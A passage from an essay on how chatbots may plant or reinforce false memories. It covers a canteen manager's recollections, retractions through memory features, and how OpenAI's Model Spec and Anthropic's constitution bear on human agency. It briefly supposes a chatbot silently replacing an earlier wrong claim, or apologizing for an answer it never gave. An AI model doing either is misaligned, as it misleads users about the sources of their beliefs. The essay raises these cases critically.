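The manager may tell the chatbot that she saw half-full plates when she visited the canteen. The chatbot wasn't there, so it has no basis for confirming this. The best reason for it to hold back comes from research on human interviewers, in which confirmation made witnesses more likely to report events they had invented. The robbery experiment fits this, but it can't show how much leaving out confirmation alone would help.

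Contradicting her would be no better, because she might be right, like the participant who doubted the tattoo. A chatbot that doesn't know what happened can ask an open question or suggest looking at notes or photos from the time.

If the chatbot was the first to mention half-full plates, it could say so. This gives the manager the information she needs to question her memory, but it also repeats the detail, and repeated suggestions are more likely to become false memories. It is an open question whether the explanation helps more than the repetition harms.

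Some people will find this cold. Someone describing an accident or a painful argument may want sympathy, and a request for evidence could sound like disbelief. The chatbot can respond to how upsetting the event was without vouching for the details. It could also be cautious only about details that matter, such as those a user wants to put in a complaint or a witness statement.

### A reason for doubt in the same sentence

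Telling people that a specific claim is doubtful probably helps more than a general notice that chatbots can make mistakes. The chatbot should state the doubt before the claim or right next to it, because doubts seem to fade faster when people learn of them afterwards.

A specific reason can also remain useful after the manager has forgotten that the claim came from a chatbot. If she remembers that the trials took place in self-service canteens, she can compare them with her own canteen and see that the result may not apply. The warning "a chatbot said so" doesn't help once she no longer connects it with the claim. She could still forget the reason, as most readers of the article on the four-day week forgot the editor's note. But that note was separate from the article, so people may remember a reason better when it is part of the claim.

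The evidence for this advice comes from studies of trivia statements and persuasive articles, not chats. Greussing and colleagues did test a chatbot disclaimer and found no effect, but it was about training data in general, so the result is little evidence about the effect of giving specific reasons.

The chatbot would also have to express doubt about the right claims. If it hedges true and false claims alike, users trust both less and learn to skip the hedges. Stating well-supported claims plainly would make the remaining doubts easier to notice.

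### "I told you this last month, and it was wrong"

Someone who learns that a chatbot is unreliable has to remember which of her beliefs came from it. A chatbot with access to old conversations could remember for her and tell her which claim was wrong, when it made the claim and what the error was. Retractions work better when they also supply another explanation. For example, if the chatbot had given the wrong cause for a change in some canteens, it should add that they had reduced their portions at the same time.

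Some of the necessary technology exists. OpenAI introduced "memory sources" in ChatGPT in 2026, and VentureBeat reports that users can see which saved memories or past chats shaped a personalized answer and correct or delete them. But the feature doesn't show everything the model drew on, so if an entry is missing, the manager can't conclude that the chatbot never told her something.

ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT remembers who said what. The article also describes a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from a user's chat history. A stored note that the school plans to remove its trays could be correct and still omit that ChatGPT suggested it.

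A chatbot that waited for a subject to come up again before correcting itself would miss most of its errors, even with good recall. Suppose it has told the manager 100 false things, she returns to 25 of those subjects, and it remembers its old answer in 83% of those cases. If it now knows better every time, it will correct about 21 errors. It could correct more by contacting her unprompted, but it would have to keep going through her old conversations, and she might not want that.

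A chatbot could also be mistaken about having told a user something. If it apologizes for an answer it never gave, it suggests a false memory of the chat to her, so it should find the old message before apologizing and link to it or quote it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the document's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

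Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's warning that a model undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Under the spec, the model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email and help her think it over, but she decides whether to send it.

*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes a rule relevant to asking first. If a request conflicts with a user's stated wish to learn a skill, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off, without lecturing her, and let her choose between handing over the task and working on it together. So if the manager has said she wants to get better at planning, GPT should offer to work through the problem with her. Otherwise it can just answer.

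The new rules on memory mostly cover what GPT remembers about the user. GPT should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier chats so that she doesn't have to repeat them. It should also distinguish what she said from what it inferred, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A model that followed this rule would be less likely to credit her with an idea she never expressed. But the distinction doesn't clearly cover an idea that GPT suggested and she accepted. For example, she said yes to removing the trays, and a note of that could leave out who proposed it.

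Other parts of the guidance could make sources either clearer or harder to track. KIberblick reports that GPT should fully and accurately answer questions about how it used context, which would help a manager who thinks to ask. But GPT "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and in Mowshowitz's summary it should work such information in silently or naturally where possible. This makes answers smoother, but it could also lead GPT to replace last month's wrong claim with the right one without mentioning the change. The manager would then have two conflicting claims and not know that both came from the same chatbot.

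Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. In one example that 日本時事新聞 describes, a user who once asked GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake, and GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. The example shows how to use something the user said, but not what to do about something GPT said.

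Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its mainline, general-access Claude models. Anthropic says that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to support people's own reasoning and not to encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. The manager may endorse relying on Claude for facts about canteens but object if she learns after the budget meeting that she presented its idea as her own.
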